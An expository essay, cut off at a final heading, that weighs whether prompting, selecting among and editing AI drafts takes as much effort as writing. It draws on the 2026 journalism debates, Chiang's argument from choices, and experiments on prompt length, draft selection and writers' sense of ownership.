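# Whether Prompting, Selecting and Editing AI Text Takes as Much Effort as Writing It

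## The claim that working with AI is as laborious as writing

A large language model is a computer program that continues or answers text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, people have used such models to draft emails, school essays, newspaper columns and whole books. Many who publish the results report that they worked hard on them, writing long instructions, throwing away most of the output and going through the rest line by line. People who make the equal-effort claim generalize from these reports that getting a good text out of a model takes as much work as writing it.

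From this claim, sceptics of AI writing conclude that using AI saved no effort and was therefore pointless, while defenders conclude that the person who did all that work is the author.

### What the person does to the text

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the text so far. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Suppose the text so far is "The meeting ran". The model might give "late" a probability of 0.5, "long" 0.3 and "smoothly" 0.1, and spread the remainder over thousands of other tokens. If one run continues with "late" and another with "smoothly", the two drafts then diverge, because each draw depends on the earlier ones. This process, called sampling, is why the same prompt gives a different text each time.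 Heiss (2026), in *AI usage*, describes the output as "statistically-likely chains of text". That description is accurate but incomplete, because "likely" here means likely given the prompt, which a person writes.

Coaching a model means steering it with prompts, examples, outlines and follow-up instructions. These become part of the text from which the model calculates its word probabilities, so they change those probabilities before it writes the draft. Curating means generating several outputs and choosing which to keep, in whole or in part. It doesn't change the probabilities, but takes advantage of the random variation between outputs. Post-editing means correcting the machine's draft by hand. The term comes from translation, where it covers both finding errors and revising them, as O'Brien (2022) explains in *How to deal with errors in machine translation*. A careful person also checks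 whether the draft is true, which can take hours without changing the text.

### The dispute of spring 2026

In late March 2026, Washington Post columnist Megan McArdle listed on X what she used AI for. Her post, reproduced in The Handbasket's *Refusing to accept an AI-poisoned future of journalism*, included research, transcribing interviews, objections to a column's thesis, trims to overlong copy, sharper podcast questions and a final fact-check, but not drafting. In a later column, quoted at length in Ingram's *Using AI to write isn’t always wrong and other heresies*, McArdle said that she never lets AI outline or write a column.

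Critics rejected that argument. Rothfeld (2026), in *new writing + a scandal in plain sight*, replied that checking facts, generating ideas and shaping interview questions are the heart of journalism, not "grunt work". Matthew Cole, in a post reprinted in Hanania's *Let Bad Writers Use AI to Compose Text* (2026), remarked that students caught using AI also say it only helped them brainstorm, outline and edit: "Yeah that's most of what writing is." The journalist Charlotte Alter made the broader point that "Any portion of that done by AI is less thinking done by you."

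Alter's reply is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI saves no effort, because if the writer did less thinking, the machine took over some of the work. *I'm Begging You* (Stephens, 2026), a New York Times column from August, has the same implication. It compares AI to an escalator for people who ought to take the stairs, an objection that makes sense only if using AI takes less effort than writing.

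The fullest account of the labour is Katie Parrott's *Writing With AI is Harder Than You Think*, published in April by Every, a company that publishes newsletters and sells AI tools. Parrott writes her essays using a long set of instructions she wrote for Claude, Anthropic's model, which takes her through fixed phases. She first answers Claude's questions about the topic, and when she struggles to answer, she sometimes realises that she has not thought the idea through. Claude then proposes an outline, and she never accepts the first one. For this essay, she told it to break up a section built around a single anecdote and move the story elsewhere. Claude next drafts the essay section by section. She roughens the sections that are close to what she wants and adds her own phrasing, and she rewrites others almost entirely. Several simulated critics then review the draft. One looks for adjectives,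 another looks for places where a general reader would get lost, and a third reads the draft as uncharitably as it can. Parrott decides which complaints to act on. The final checks cover machine-sounding phrases, house style and slack sentences.

That is a lot of work, most of it coaching and post-editing. But Parrott's title claims only that it is harder than people think, and she grants that the initial output "comes faster". She does not give her total hours, and she did not also write the essay without the model, so the effort of the two methods cannot be compared. A reader who commented on the essay at Every uses many of the same prompts and steps and finds the process "really easy". One comment is thin evidence, but like Parrott's account, it is a person's report of how the work felt.

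### Stages of writing and measures of effort

Whether such work counts as writing depends on what writing consists of. The classic division comes from a 1981 paper by Linda Flower and John Hayes, who proposed three processes: planning, translating (putting ideas into sentences) and reviewing. Writers move back and forth between these processes rather than completing them in order. Thomson (2026), rereading the paper in *the process of writing*, stresses that planning happens in mid-sentence and that a writer may revise a phrase before it reaches the page.

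A model can take over one of these processes and leave another to the person. The letter in Scientific American's *The ghost in the machine* (2026) began as dictation. The writer talked through the points, and an AI transcribed the speech and assembled it into a structured text, so the writer did the planning while the AI supplied some of the wording. Parrott's case is less clear-cut because her model produces outlines as well as sentences, and she rejects or repairs both.

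Cole meant his remark as a criticism, but it supports the defender's case. If brainstorming, outlining and editing are most of writing, then a person who does those and leaves the first wording to Claude has done most of the writing. This holds only to the extent that the person does them. Requarth (2026), in *Feels like thinking*, doubts that people who plan with a model can tell afterwards which ideas were their own.

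In *Modeling and Remodeling Writing*, Hayes (2012) changed the theory so that revision was no longer a separate process. A person who revises detects a problem, plans a solution, puts it into language and transcribes it, which is all of writing on a smaller scale. By this standard, Parrott is writing whenever she replaces a machine's sentence with her own, but only looking for problems when she reads a sentence and keeps it. How much of editing is writing in this sense depends on what the editor looks for. Hayes recalls studies in which first-year college students attended mainly to spelling and grammar when revising, while experienced revisers also dealt with organisation. Eight minutes of instruction in what the experienced revisers did dramatically improved the students' revisions. So two people who say they "edited the AI draft" may have done very different things.

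"As much work" is also vague. Researchers who study post-editing, including O'Brien, distinguish three kinds of effort. Temporal effort is the time a task takes. Technical effort is the keystrokes and changes it needs. Cognitive effort is the mental load it imposes, which researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from signs such as pauses and eye movements.

Time, mental effort and typing can vary separately. An editor who suspects an error may study a fluent paragraph for ten minutes and then change only one date. Parrott reports losing twenty minutes over a single word that she can hear but cannot find. Someone who dictates a letter saves typing but perhaps no thinking. The distinction also resolves some of the conflict between Alter and the sceptic, since Alter is talking about cognitive effort and the sceptic is usually talking about time. A writer could spend a whole afternoon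 working with a model and still think less than they would have in an afternoon of writing.

### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the defender's argument runs as follows.

1. Good AI text needs heavy human work.
2. That work is as large as the work of writing the text.
3. It is the same kind of work.
4. Work of that size and kind earns authorship.

The sceptic needs only the first two. If a good text takes as much work with the model as without it, using the model saved no work, even if that work was checking rather than writing. The defender needs all four, because a person can work for as long as a writer does at something other than writing. Evidence that working with AI takes less work than writing therefore weakens both arguments, while evidence that it is a different kind of work weakens only the defender's.

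How much work a text needs (premise 1) depends on what it is for. O'Brien notes that a machine translation may need no correction if the reader only wants the gist. The premise seems more plausible for ambitious prose. Albergotti (2026), in *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, holds that nobody gets a high-quality article from a model in one shot, even after trying to make it imitate their style. But the same article cites Michigan researchers who found that readers with graduate training in writing preferred human prose to that of off-the-shelf chatbots, then preferred the models' prose once the researchers had trained them further on good human writing. If that result holds widely, somebody can do much of the work once, in advance, instead of repeating it for every text. Parrott does this on a small scale, having built her instructions to Claude once and publishing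 every week.

Premise 2 compares the work of producing a text with AI to the work the same person would do to write one of equal quality alone. The second amount is nearly always a guess, and it varies widely from person to person. Yglesias, whose strength is writing quickly, sees little upside in machine prose for himself (*Journalists should use A.I. more*, 2026), and Hanania says much the same. Alex Heath, an independent technology reporter, told Wired that he had always hated getting from nothing to a first draft, and he now dictates his ideas and has Claude write it. For fast writers the equal-effort claim may well be true, which gives them a reason not to use AI for prose. The people who keep using it are probably those for whom the claim is false, or who think that the text comes out better.

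The need to check AI text gives the sceptic a stronger argument. An anonymous commenter on Slashdot (2026), a technology news site, points out that a programmer can often check a model's code by running it, whereas a writer who checks a model's prose has to do the research that the model was supposed to spare them. This reasoning is sound, but it applies much less to a short story or a personal essay than to text full of facts and quotations.

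On premise 3, Hayes's account of revision favours the defender wherever the person rewrites the AI's text. *Why Scholars and Students Should Write Their Own Sentences and Paragraphs* (2026) makes the opposing case in reply to Daniel Kodsi, the editor of the Philosophers' Magazine, who ranks AI with dictionaries, style guides and human editors as a support for writers. It argues that scholars who compose their own paragraphs build the logical connections between their beliefs, which let them answer critics and correct one claim without giving up the rest. A person who approves a machine's paragraph might agree with every sentence in it and still lack those connections. The fiction writer Ted Chiang challenges the same premise, arguing that writing consists of a great many choices and that a short prompt contains few of them.

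Stephens rejects premise 4, claiming that editing an AI draft does not make it yours. He gives no argument for this, but one can be made from ghostwriting. A ghostwriter writes the book, yet the client's name goes on the cover. By custom, at least, labour alone is not enough to make someone the author.

Not everyone who claims authorship appeals to labour. In August 2026 the investor Stanley Druckenmiller told a reporter that he uses AI for writing as he uses a calculator for sums, which suggests that he uses it to save work. A detection program had rated his Wall Street Journal opinion piece as entirely machine-written, but he called the piece his because it carried his name and his message. The Journal's opinion editor, Paul Gigot, likewise asked only whether a piece reflects "an author's original argument" and whether the author has the standing to make it. Santiago Schnell, then provost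 of Dartmouth College, did appeal to labour when the same program gave the same rating to his column in the Washington Post. He said that he himself develops the ideas, does the research, weighs the evidence, settles the structure, prepares drafts and decides what appears in the final text. Disproving the equal-effort claim would weaken an argument like Schnell's but would not affect Druckenmiller's.

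### Work that is substantial but smaller than writing

A person can put substantial work into AI text and still do less than writing it would have taken. This may well be the most common case among careful users, but sceptics and defenders both overlook it.

Nick Lichtenberg, a writer at Fortune, often puts press releases or analysts' notes into AI tools and then edits the articles they produce. Citing a Wall Street Journal report, Ingram writes that Lichtenberg produced more stories in six months than any colleague did in a year, including seven on one Wednesday in February. The tools clearly saved him some work. Yet he usually takes the sole byline, and Fortune's editor in chief, Alyson Shontell, defended his claim to the stories by estimating that "more than 50% is Nick", a remark The Handbasket quotes with some disgust.

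Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing*, asked 379 people to produce an essay or story of 200 to 250 words. Each could write alone for $3 or work with ChatGPT for a randomly drawn fee between $1.50 and $4.50. For one group, ChatGPT only polished the text. For the second group, it wrote the first draft, and the person gave it feedback, judged its revisions and put together the final version. People in the second group were willing to give up $0.85 on average for this help, 28 per cent of the fee for writing alone. They probably expected less work, though some may have been paying for a better text. Both kinds of help reduced writing time, but working from ChatGPT's draft also left people less satisfied and less willing to take responsibility for problems in the text. The dollar figure should carry little weight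 today, because current models are far better than that version of ChatGPT and a short paid task differs from writing a newspaper column.

In cases like these the sceptic's conclusion is false, because the machine saved something. The defender's argument also fails, because premise 2 is false. A weaker version survives, in which enough work of the right kind might earn authorship even if writing the text would have taken more. Anyone who defends this version has to say how much work is enough and what unit to measure it in. Shontell's threshold of "more than 50%" leaves unclear whether it refers to minutes, words or ideas.

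## Prompting: how much of a text the instructions decide

The share of a text that a prompt decides could also be measured in choices. In the New Yorker essay *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, Chiang (2024) argues that people who write fiction choose almost every word they type, "consciously or unconsciously", so a 10,000-word story takes roughly 10,000 choices. Someone who writes a 100-word prompt has made about 100. He says the model fills in the rest either by averaging other writers' choices, which makes the text bland, or by mimicking one writer, which makes it derivative.

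Chiang allows for one exception, an imagined program that takes 100,000 words of prompts over many sessions and turns them into an entirely different 100,000 words, the novel its user had in mind. That user could "perhaps deserve to be called the author". He says much the same of anyone who steers an image generator with tens of thousands of words, and mentions the film director Bennett Miller, who prompted one at great length. But he doesn't expect a company to sell the novel-writing program, because using it would take as much effort as writing a novel from scratch, and the selling point of these products is that they generate vastly more than the user puts in.

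Chiang and the defender both think that prompting can earn authorship if it involves as much deciding as writing does, but they disagree about whether anyone prompts like that. The commercial argument doesn't settle this disagreement. Companies have little reason to require 100,000 words of prompts, but people can still type that many into an ordinary chatbot over many sessions, and Parrott's long instructions to Claude are a step in that direction.

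### What the count leaves out

The figure of 10,000 choices is too high, as Chiang half admits by saying that he is oversimplifying. Grammar and idiom determine many of a writer's words, such as the "of" after "in spite". *Even if AI makes art, it may be bad for culture*, an essay that partly defends Chiang, quotes a Gene Wolfe novel on how much of our speech consists of "set locutions". But grammar and idiom determine words in the prompt too, so it contains at most 100 choices. Even if only one word in ten of the story were a real choice, the story would still contain 1,000.

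A more serious problem with the figure of 100 is that some words in a prompt affect the text far more than others. The instruction "Tell it as letters from the landlord" is seven words long and changes every sentence of a story. But countless sets of letters would fit it, so a prompt can influence every word of a text without determining any of them. Chiang's answer is that art requires choices "at every scale". He doubts that anyone could replace each sentence of a thriller with one that means the same and keep the book as entertaining. He seems right about thrillers, but exact wording matters less in a business report, where a paraphrase would often work just as well. Chiang accepts that nobody expects most reports and e-mails to embody thousands of choices.

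Oliver (2024), in *Why Ted Chiang was wrong*, objects that people can prompt repeatedly and that the output changes a great deal with what they ask for. Twenty 100-word prompts add up to 2,000 words of instructions, but how much more the person decides depends on what those prompts contain. Someone who types "make it punchier" a dozen times lets the model decide each time what "punchier" means.

Cao (2026) makes this point about creative work in general in *What Makes Creation Human?*, arguing that a person can enter many prompts, regenerate repeatedly and pick the final version while staying mostly within the possibilities the system offered. Cao's test is whether the person's reasons, which may change along the way, shape the course of the work. The person must also be able to reject the system's default direction. Parrott, who overrules Claude's outlines, seems to pass this test.

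In an interview with Erickson (2025), *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention*, Chiang recast his argument in terms of controls. An airplane can move in more ways than a car, so a pilot's yoke needs more degrees of freedom than a steering wheel. Photoshop gives an artist many ways to change a picture, while a short text prompt gives few. Good controls are also predictable, so a practised user knows what each operation will do. Re-prompting adds degrees of freedom but does less for predictability, because a new round of sampling can change sentences the user wanted to keep. The surest way to get an exact sentence into a text is to write it. In *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (Center for Digital Humanities, Princeton, 2025), Chiang says that a writer's medium is sentences and that he doesn't know what a technology for controlling them better would look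 like.

Much writing doesn't feel like choosing. Oliver points out that some pages come without conscious effort, while others take labour. Chiang accounts for the easy pages by saying that writers can choose "unconsciously", but then the number of choices is a poor guide to effort. A fluent writer might make a thousand choices in an effortless hour, while someone who toils over a prompt for a day may work harder and make fewer. The argument from choices therefore counts against premise 3, that the work is of the same kind as writing, but barely affects premise 2, about the amount of work.

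Wong (2024), in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art*, disputes the link between choices and art, and asks what ratio of human decisions to story length would qualify something as art. For one famous Dada collage, the artist dropped strips of paper and pasted them where they landed. Salvador Dalí fired ink-filled bullets at lithographic stones, and Samuel Beckett and John Cage used chance in composing texts. The French art establishment ridiculed Manet and Monet because their canvases were less realistic than academic painting and took less effort. Wong concludes that effort does not define art. Chiang himself denies that art has to involve tedium, but these examples do count against requiring a minimum number of choices. They don't support people who claim authorship because they worked hard on their prompts, since the hours spent are irrelevant if a few good decisions are enough.

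A model also differs from falling paper in where the rest of the work comes from. Chiang, talking to Erickson, compared a model to a kiosk in front of a vast library. A customer types in an idea for a plot, and a librarian finds the closest book, changes the proper nouns and hands over the text, so the customer is not its author. Chiang doesn't object to chance itself. Philip K. Dick threw coins and consulted the I Ching, an ancient Chinese book of divination, to decide what would happen in *The Man in the High Castle*, but he still wrote the novel himself, and using chance didn't make the writing faster. The kiosk comparison works best for short requests. The more detail a request contains, the less likely any book in the library is to fit it, and a 100,000-word request would match none of them.

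### When the prompt is as long as the story

Joshi and Vogel (2024) tested a small version of Chiang's imaginary program in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*. They asked people recruited online for stories of 150 to 200 words about three nouns, such as "boy, boat, cat". In their first experiment, 31 people each wrote one story without AI and prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, for three more. The software set a different minimum length for each of the three prompts: 3, 50 or 150 words. Participants could submit each prompt only once and could not edit the resulting story. After each story, they rated the mental demand and effort of the task and answered four questions about psychological ownership: whether the story felt like theirs, whether they felt responsible for it, and how personally and emotionally connected to it they felt. All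 ratings ran from 1 to 7. The averages were as follows.

| What the person wrote | Minutes | Mental demand | Effort | Psychological ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, 3-word minimum | 5.26 | 1.61 | 1.39 | 1.80 |
| Prompt, 50–100 words | 3.88 | 2.68 | 3.39 | 3.90 |
| Prompt, 150–200 words | 8.37 | 3.90 | 3.94 | 4.57 |
| The story itself | 9.54 | 4.10 | 4.35 | 6.29 |

Writing the longest prompts took 8.37 minutes, compared with 9.54 for writing the story, and mental demand was 3.90 for the prompts and 4.10 for the story. The differences in time, mental demand and effort were not statistically significant. This is about as close as an experiment with a single prompt has come to supporting the claim that prompting takes as much effort as writing. However, people felt much less ownership of the story when they prompted for it than when they wrote it (4.57 against 6.29), and that difference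 was statistically significant.

The content of the prompts explains why prompting and writing took such similar work. Joshi and Vogel sorted the 62 prompts from the two longer conditions. Only 4 consisted purely of instructions, 33 mixed instructions with details of the plot, and 25 were all plot and read like partly finished stories. In the longest condition, people typed about 160 words at 19 words a minute, compared with about 171 words at 18 words a minute when they wrote the story themselves. So roughly half of the time saved came from the prompts being shorter. The word minimum accounts for much of the similarity, because someone who has to supply 150 words of plot for a 150-word story is more or less writing the story, which the model then rewrites.

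In a third experiment, with 156 new participants, people who used an ordinary chat interface with no minimum prompt length wrote prompts of 35 words on average for a story of the same length as before. Joshi and Vogel then discouraged short prompts by making people hold down the submit button for longer the fewer words they had typed, up to 20 seconds in one group and 60 in another. The average rose to about 75 words in both groups, but most people wrote either fewer than 50 words or more than 150. One participant explained that holding the button took "far less time and effort" than writing the stories. A 35-word prompt is shorter than those in the table's second row, which took two-fifths as long as writing. Premise 2 therefore looks false for a single prompt of the length people choose for themselves.

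The second experiment tested whether longer prompts would close the gap in ownership. Another 34 people wrote prompts of 150 to 200, 175 to 200 and 200 to 250 words, and again one story without AI. Ownership averaged 4.69, 4.70 and 4.54 for the three prompt lengths and 6.19 for the unaided story. With the longest prompts, people typed at least as many words as they got back, so by Chiang's count they had made as many choices as a writer, but they still didn't feel the story was fully theirs.

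One likely reason is that many of those choices never reached the story. Joshi and Vogel scored how similar in meaning each prompt was to the resulting text, with 1 for identical texts. In the first experiment, the score, which is not the percentage of the prompt that survived, rose from 0.27 for the shortest prompts to 0.59 for the longest. In the second experiment, the longer prompts were no closer to their stories. Cao's condition is that a person's reasons must affect the work, and a word that the model paraphrases away decides little about the finished text, even though the person chose it.

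The experiments used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is obsolete. Joshi and Vogel also ran the same prompts through GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o and found the stories no closer to the prompts, but those models are now old too. Participants made one attempt and did no editing, which is not how careful users work. The recorded time covers only writing the prompt, so it leaves out reading, re-prompting and correcting. The timing was also rough. People took longer on average with the 3-word minimum than with 50 to 100 words, and the times varied very widely, which suggests that a few people got stuck or distracted.

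The lack of a significant difference also doesn't show that the longest prompts took as much time as writing. Individual times varied so much (the standard deviations were 4.91 minutes for the longest prompts and 6.83 for writing) that a true saving of two minutes, a fifth of the writing time, could easily go undetected in a sample of 31. To show equality, a researcher would have to specify in advance how small a difference is negligible and then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. The second experiment again found no significant difference in time or mental demand between 150-word prompts and unaided writing. This makes a very large saving less likely, but two null results from small samples don't prove that the effort is the same.

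### More thought or more words

*Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (Joshi and Vogel, 2026), a follow-up that first appeared in 2025, used the newer GPT-4.5 Preview. People could submit short prompts, but anyone who typed fewer than 150 words had to hold down the button for up to a minute or, in another condition, move a slider up and down as many as 225 times. With a normal button, the median prompt among the 29 participants was 15 words long, and the median ownership score was 28 on a scale that now ran from 0 to 100. The medians rose to 35 words and 41 with the delayed button, and to 49 words and 47.5 with the slider. Everyone used the normal button first, so practice may account for some of the increase.

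Another 30 people did the same tasks while an AI generated questions to help them extend the prompt, such as how the relationship between the characters influences the story. With the slider or the delay, median prompt length rose to about 150 words. Ownership was not significantly higher than in the first group. With the delayed button it rose from 41 to 59, so the suggestions may have helped somewhat, but the groups were too small to rule out chance. In both experiments, ownership was more closely related to mental demand than to the number of words, and Joshi and Vogel conclude that mental demand contributed most. If so, writing a long prompt makes people feel like authors mainly because it usually takes thought, and lengthening it with someone else's ideas has less effect.

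Some of the effect comes from something other than thinking about the story, though. One participant said that moving the slider, which decided nothing about the story, "felt like work" and created a slightly deeper connection for that reason. One comment doesn't show that this reaction is common, but it is a reason not to treat people's sense of ownership as evidence of how much their prompts determined. Neither follow-up experiment included unaided writing, so they can't show whether a newer model changes how the effort of prompting compares with that of writing.

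Later research supports the finding that people feel little ownership of text they produce with an ordinary chatbot. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) compared ordinary ChatGPT with several versions designed to slow the user down and with writing without a chatbot. Ownership averaged 2.00 with ordinary ChatGPT and was higher with every alternative. Some versions raised it by drawing out the person's own position before the model elaborated on it. Others made the model's text so awkward to reuse that people reconstructed it or wrote their own, so the increase in those versions does little to support the case for prompting.

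The order of work also seems to matter. In *PeerPen* (2026), a study of a tool for writing supportive messages to people with mental health problems, participants who wrote first and then revised with the AI described the process as collaborative, and one called it "about a 50-50 effort". When the system supplied the text and participants edited it, several called themselves proofreaders. A draft given to a model for revision is also a prompt, and probably the kind that determines most of the text.

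### Instructions that serve many texts

Chiang counts each prompt towards only one text, but regular users such as Parrott reuse the same instructions. Suppose a columnist writes 3,000 words of instructions and uses them for fifty columns. That is 60 words of work per column, but all 3,000 words shape each one. Reusing the instructions lets the columnist determine more of each text with less effort per text. This supports a defence of prompting based on control over the text but weakens one based on labour.

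*Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026) tested a very small version of such a guide. The 176 participants wrote an email unaided, a proposal with next-sentence suggestions from GPT-4o, and a cover letter with suggestions from a "coach" called Emma. Half first submitted a sample of their own writing. GPT-4o summarized it as five characteristics, such as tone and sentence structure, and the software added these to every request for a suggestion.

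With AI help, ownership fell by 1.03 points on the proposal and 0.85 on the cover letter, on a 7-point scale, compared with the unaided email. The style profile restored about 0.43 points, even though people with a profile accepted about five percentage points more of the AI's wording. Workload fell by about 0.9 points with AI help, whether or not people had a profile. Since the three tasks were different genres, some of the drop in ownership may come from the genre rather than the AI. The evidence for the profile's effect is stronger because Zhang and colleagues assigned profiles at random.

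The profile may have carried some of the writers' earlier choices into the new text, or it may just have made the machine's sentences feel familiar. *Vibe Interventions* (2026) cites earlier research in which more influence over the text increased writers' sense of ownership but personalisation alone did not. Cao gives reason to be cautious about any guide built from past work, because a system may have learned that a person used to like blue without understanding why blue is right for this picture. Parrott's guide has the same weakness in principle, but she also steers each new essay individually.

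Long conversations also raise the number of choices, because earlier instructions continue to affect what the model writes later. *Creating a digital poet* (Tohar, Hayat and Leshem, 2026) describes a seven-month poetry workshop with GPT-4. In each session the researchers introduced a poetic principle, had the model draft poems, criticised them and asked for revisions. The model then summarised the principle as a rule for later sessions. By the end, the prompt for new poems was "Please generate X poems". By Chiang's arithmetic that is four choices for thirty poems, which is plainly wrong because it leaves out the months of criticism that preceded the prompt.

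How much the criticism decided is harder to establish. Fifty humanities students and graduates each judged six poems, half of them by established poets, and labelled 54 per cent of the human poems and 52 per cent of the machine's as human. But Tohar and colleagues did not test poems that GPT-4 wrote without the workshop, and earlier research had already found that readers often struggle to tell AI poems from human ones. The researchers also tried and failed to teach consistent rhyme and metre, so that part of the coaching had no lasting effect on the poems.

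GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 Preview are all well behind the models of late 2026. When a model follows instructions more exactly, the same style guide or conversation determines more of the text. Such a model also produces an acceptable draft from a shorter prompt, so people have less reason to write a long one. Users who care about every sentence will benefit mostly from the added control, while people who would have typed fifteen words anyway will be more likely to get an acceptable draft.

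A commercial publisher released a collection of poems from the poets' workshop under the name Naomi Efron, which the model had chosen for itself. Tohar and Leshem, who coached the model, describe it as the book's author.

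## Selecting: what choosing among drafts costs and adds

Running a prompt again takes almost no effort, so most of the work in curating is reading the drafts and then keeping one or combining passages from several. When people say they worked hard on an AI text, they are often counting the discarded drafts as part of that work. Reading drafts can take as long as writing the text would have, but the person who chooses one decides very little of what it says.

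### How much a choice decides

If a person keeps one of eight drafts, someone else can find out which by asking three yes-or-no questions, each of which halves the number of drafts it could be. In general, keeping one of n drafts settles at most log₂(n) such questions, where log₂(n) is the power to which 2 must be raised to give n. That is about 3.3 for ten drafts and 16.6 for 100,000. These are upper limits because some choices are easy to predict. If nine of the ten drafts are obviously bad, nearly anyone would keep the tenth, so the choice depends less on who makes it.

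A writer choosing among ten equally good adjectives settles about 3.3 yes-or-no questions, as does a person choosing among ten equally good drafts, but the writer then goes on to choose the next word. Picking a draft affects every sentence of the final text, since another draft would have had different sentences. But the person can't reject one sentence and keep the next without starting to edit.

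Splicing lets someone choose each paragraph separately instead of taking a whole draft. If eight drafts make the same ten points in the same order, one per paragraph, someone who takes the best version of each paragraph settles 30 yes-or-no questions instead of 3, with no more reading. Selecting in rounds has a similar effect. Keeping one of 100 drafts settles 6.6 questions. Someone who generates ten drafts, keeps one, asks for ten variations on it and continues for ten rounds settles 33, also after reading 100 drafts. Both 30 and 33 are still tiny compared with the information in a 1,000-word text.

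### Diminishing returns

Choosing among drafts can improve a text even if it decides little about the text. Suppose the quality of drafts follows a normal distribution, a bell-shaped curve in which about two-thirds of values lie within one standard deviation of the average. The table gives the expected quality of the best draft and the time it takes to read all the drafts, if each is 1,000 words long and the person reads 240 words a minute.

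| Drafts | Reading time | Best draft, in standard deviations above average | Questions settled, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 minutes | 0.56 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 21 minutes | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 42 minutes | 1.54 | 3.3 |
| 13 | 54 minutes | 1.67 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 7 hours | 2.51 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 69 hours | 3.24 | 10.0 |

If the average draft scores 60 out of 100 and the standard deviation is 10 points, the best of ten should score about 75, the best of 100 about 85 and the best of 1,000 about 92. The second draft raises the expected best score by more than five points, while the tenth raises it by about half a point and takes just as long to read.

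The reading speed of 240 words a minute is close to the average in Brysbaert's *How many words do we read per minute?* (2024), which pooled 190 studies and found 238 words a minute for English non-fiction, with most adults between 175 and 300. Writing is far slower. The people who wrote stories unaided for Joshi and Vogel managed 18 words a minute, and *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites an older estimate of 19. At 18 words a minute, writing 1,000 words takes about 56 minutes, roughly as long as reading 13 drafts of that length. The ratio is 240 divided by 18, so it is the same for texts of any length if both speeds stay the same.

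Premise 2 of the defender's argument, that the work takes as much effort as writing, can therefore be true of someone who curates heavily. But that person took an hour to make a choice equivalent to answering fewer than four yes-or-no questions, and more than half of the hour went on raising the expected quality of the best draft from 1.16 to 1.67 standard deviations above the mean.

The break-even point of 13 drafts assumes that drafts arrive instantly and that the person reads each one in full, only once, before choosing. It leaves out prompting, checking and editing. Ronald Carver, a reading researcher whose work Brysbaert reviews, put skimming at 450 words a minute and reading to learn at 200. The break-even point would be 25 drafts at the first speed and 11 at the second. Giving up on bad drafts after a paragraph would raise it, and rereading the good ones to compare them would lower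 it. The writing speed is the least certain number, since it comes from people writing very short stories for an online experiment. A columnist who needs four hours to write 1,000 words could read 58 drafts in that time.

The gains in the table also assume that the person recognises the best draft. If their judgement is imperfect, the expected gain is multiplied by the correlation between their ratings and the drafts' actual quality. At a correlation of 0.5, choosing from ten drafts gains 0.77 standard deviations instead of 1.54. If a model's drafts are all competent and much alike, the standard deviation is small, so even a perfect judge gains little. The University of Iowa (2026) warns in its advice on AI that a ten-minute task can easily take twenty because users compare versions that are "all more or less fine". It suggests setting a limit in advance, such as two drafts, then picking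 one and editing it.

### Choosing headlines

Selecting should save the most effort when the drafts are very short. Ding, Smith-Renner and colleagues tested this with news headlines in July 2022 (*Harnessing the Power of LLMs*, 2023). They divided 40 freelancers with experience in journalism, editing or writing into four groups of ten, and each person produced headlines for 20 articles. The first group wrote the headlines themselves. The second chose from three headlines by GPT-3.5, a leading model at the time. The third picked keywords that the model had extracted from the article, then chose from three headlines containing them. The fourth did the same but could also edit the headline they chose.

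Twenty experienced headline reviewers then ranked six headlines for each article, with 1 as the best. The six were one headline from each group, the published original, and one the model produced with no human involved.

| How the headline came about | Minutes creating 20 headlines | Minutes including reading the articles | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 37 | 66 | 3.8 |
| Chosen from three | 11 | 56 | 3.7 |
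| Keywords, then chosen from three | 14 | 47 | 3.4 |
| Keywords, chosen, then edited | 33 | 55 | 3.4 |
| Model alone | – | – | 3.2 |
| Published original | – | – | 3.2 |

Post-editing took more than twice as long as selecting and did not improve the headlines' rank. But once Ding and colleagues included the time spent reading the articles, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant. People who only selected spent 45 minutes on the articles, while those who wrote by hand spent 29. With ten people in each group, that gap may be chance, though it would make sense if choosing a headline requires knowing the article as well as writing one does. People also did not find selecting significantly easier.

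Headlines that people picked from three options ranked lower, on average, than those the model produced alone. Choosing at random should have matched the model's average, and choosing well should have beaten it by up to 0.85 standard deviations. Perhaps the freelancers preferred headlines the reviewers disliked. The model's rank also depends on just 20 headlines, which all the reviewers saw, so its rank may partly reflect luck. Still, the experiment provides no evidence that choosing improved the headlines. Picking keywords, a simple form of coaching, did help compared with selecting alone.

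### Accepting suggestions

Some writing software offers to finish a sentence whenever the writer pauses, so the writer is selecting every few seconds. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,291 sessions in which people wrote a short opinion about social media. In about two-thirds of the sessions, a version of GPT-3 that favoured one side offered suggestions. People who received suggestions took about 31 per cent of their text from the model but finished only about 7.5 per cent sooner, in roughly 249 seconds instead of 269. The paper estimates that they spent at least 37 to 42 of those seconds evaluating suggestions.

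Mental effort may have fallen more than time did. In separate interviews with 19 people who had used the same kind of assistant, one said that thinking of a sentence was harder than reading a suggestion and judging whether it was right. Several people accepted sentences they would not have written, or points that had not occurred to them, because nothing in them seemed wrong. Bhat and colleagues describe this as a shift from writers asking "What do I think about this?" to asking whether they agree.

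That counts against premise 3, that the work is the same kind of work as writing. But the assistant interrupted people before they had finished thinking. Someone who works out an argument before requesting ten drafts can judge the drafts against it.

### The Guardian's essay by GPT-3

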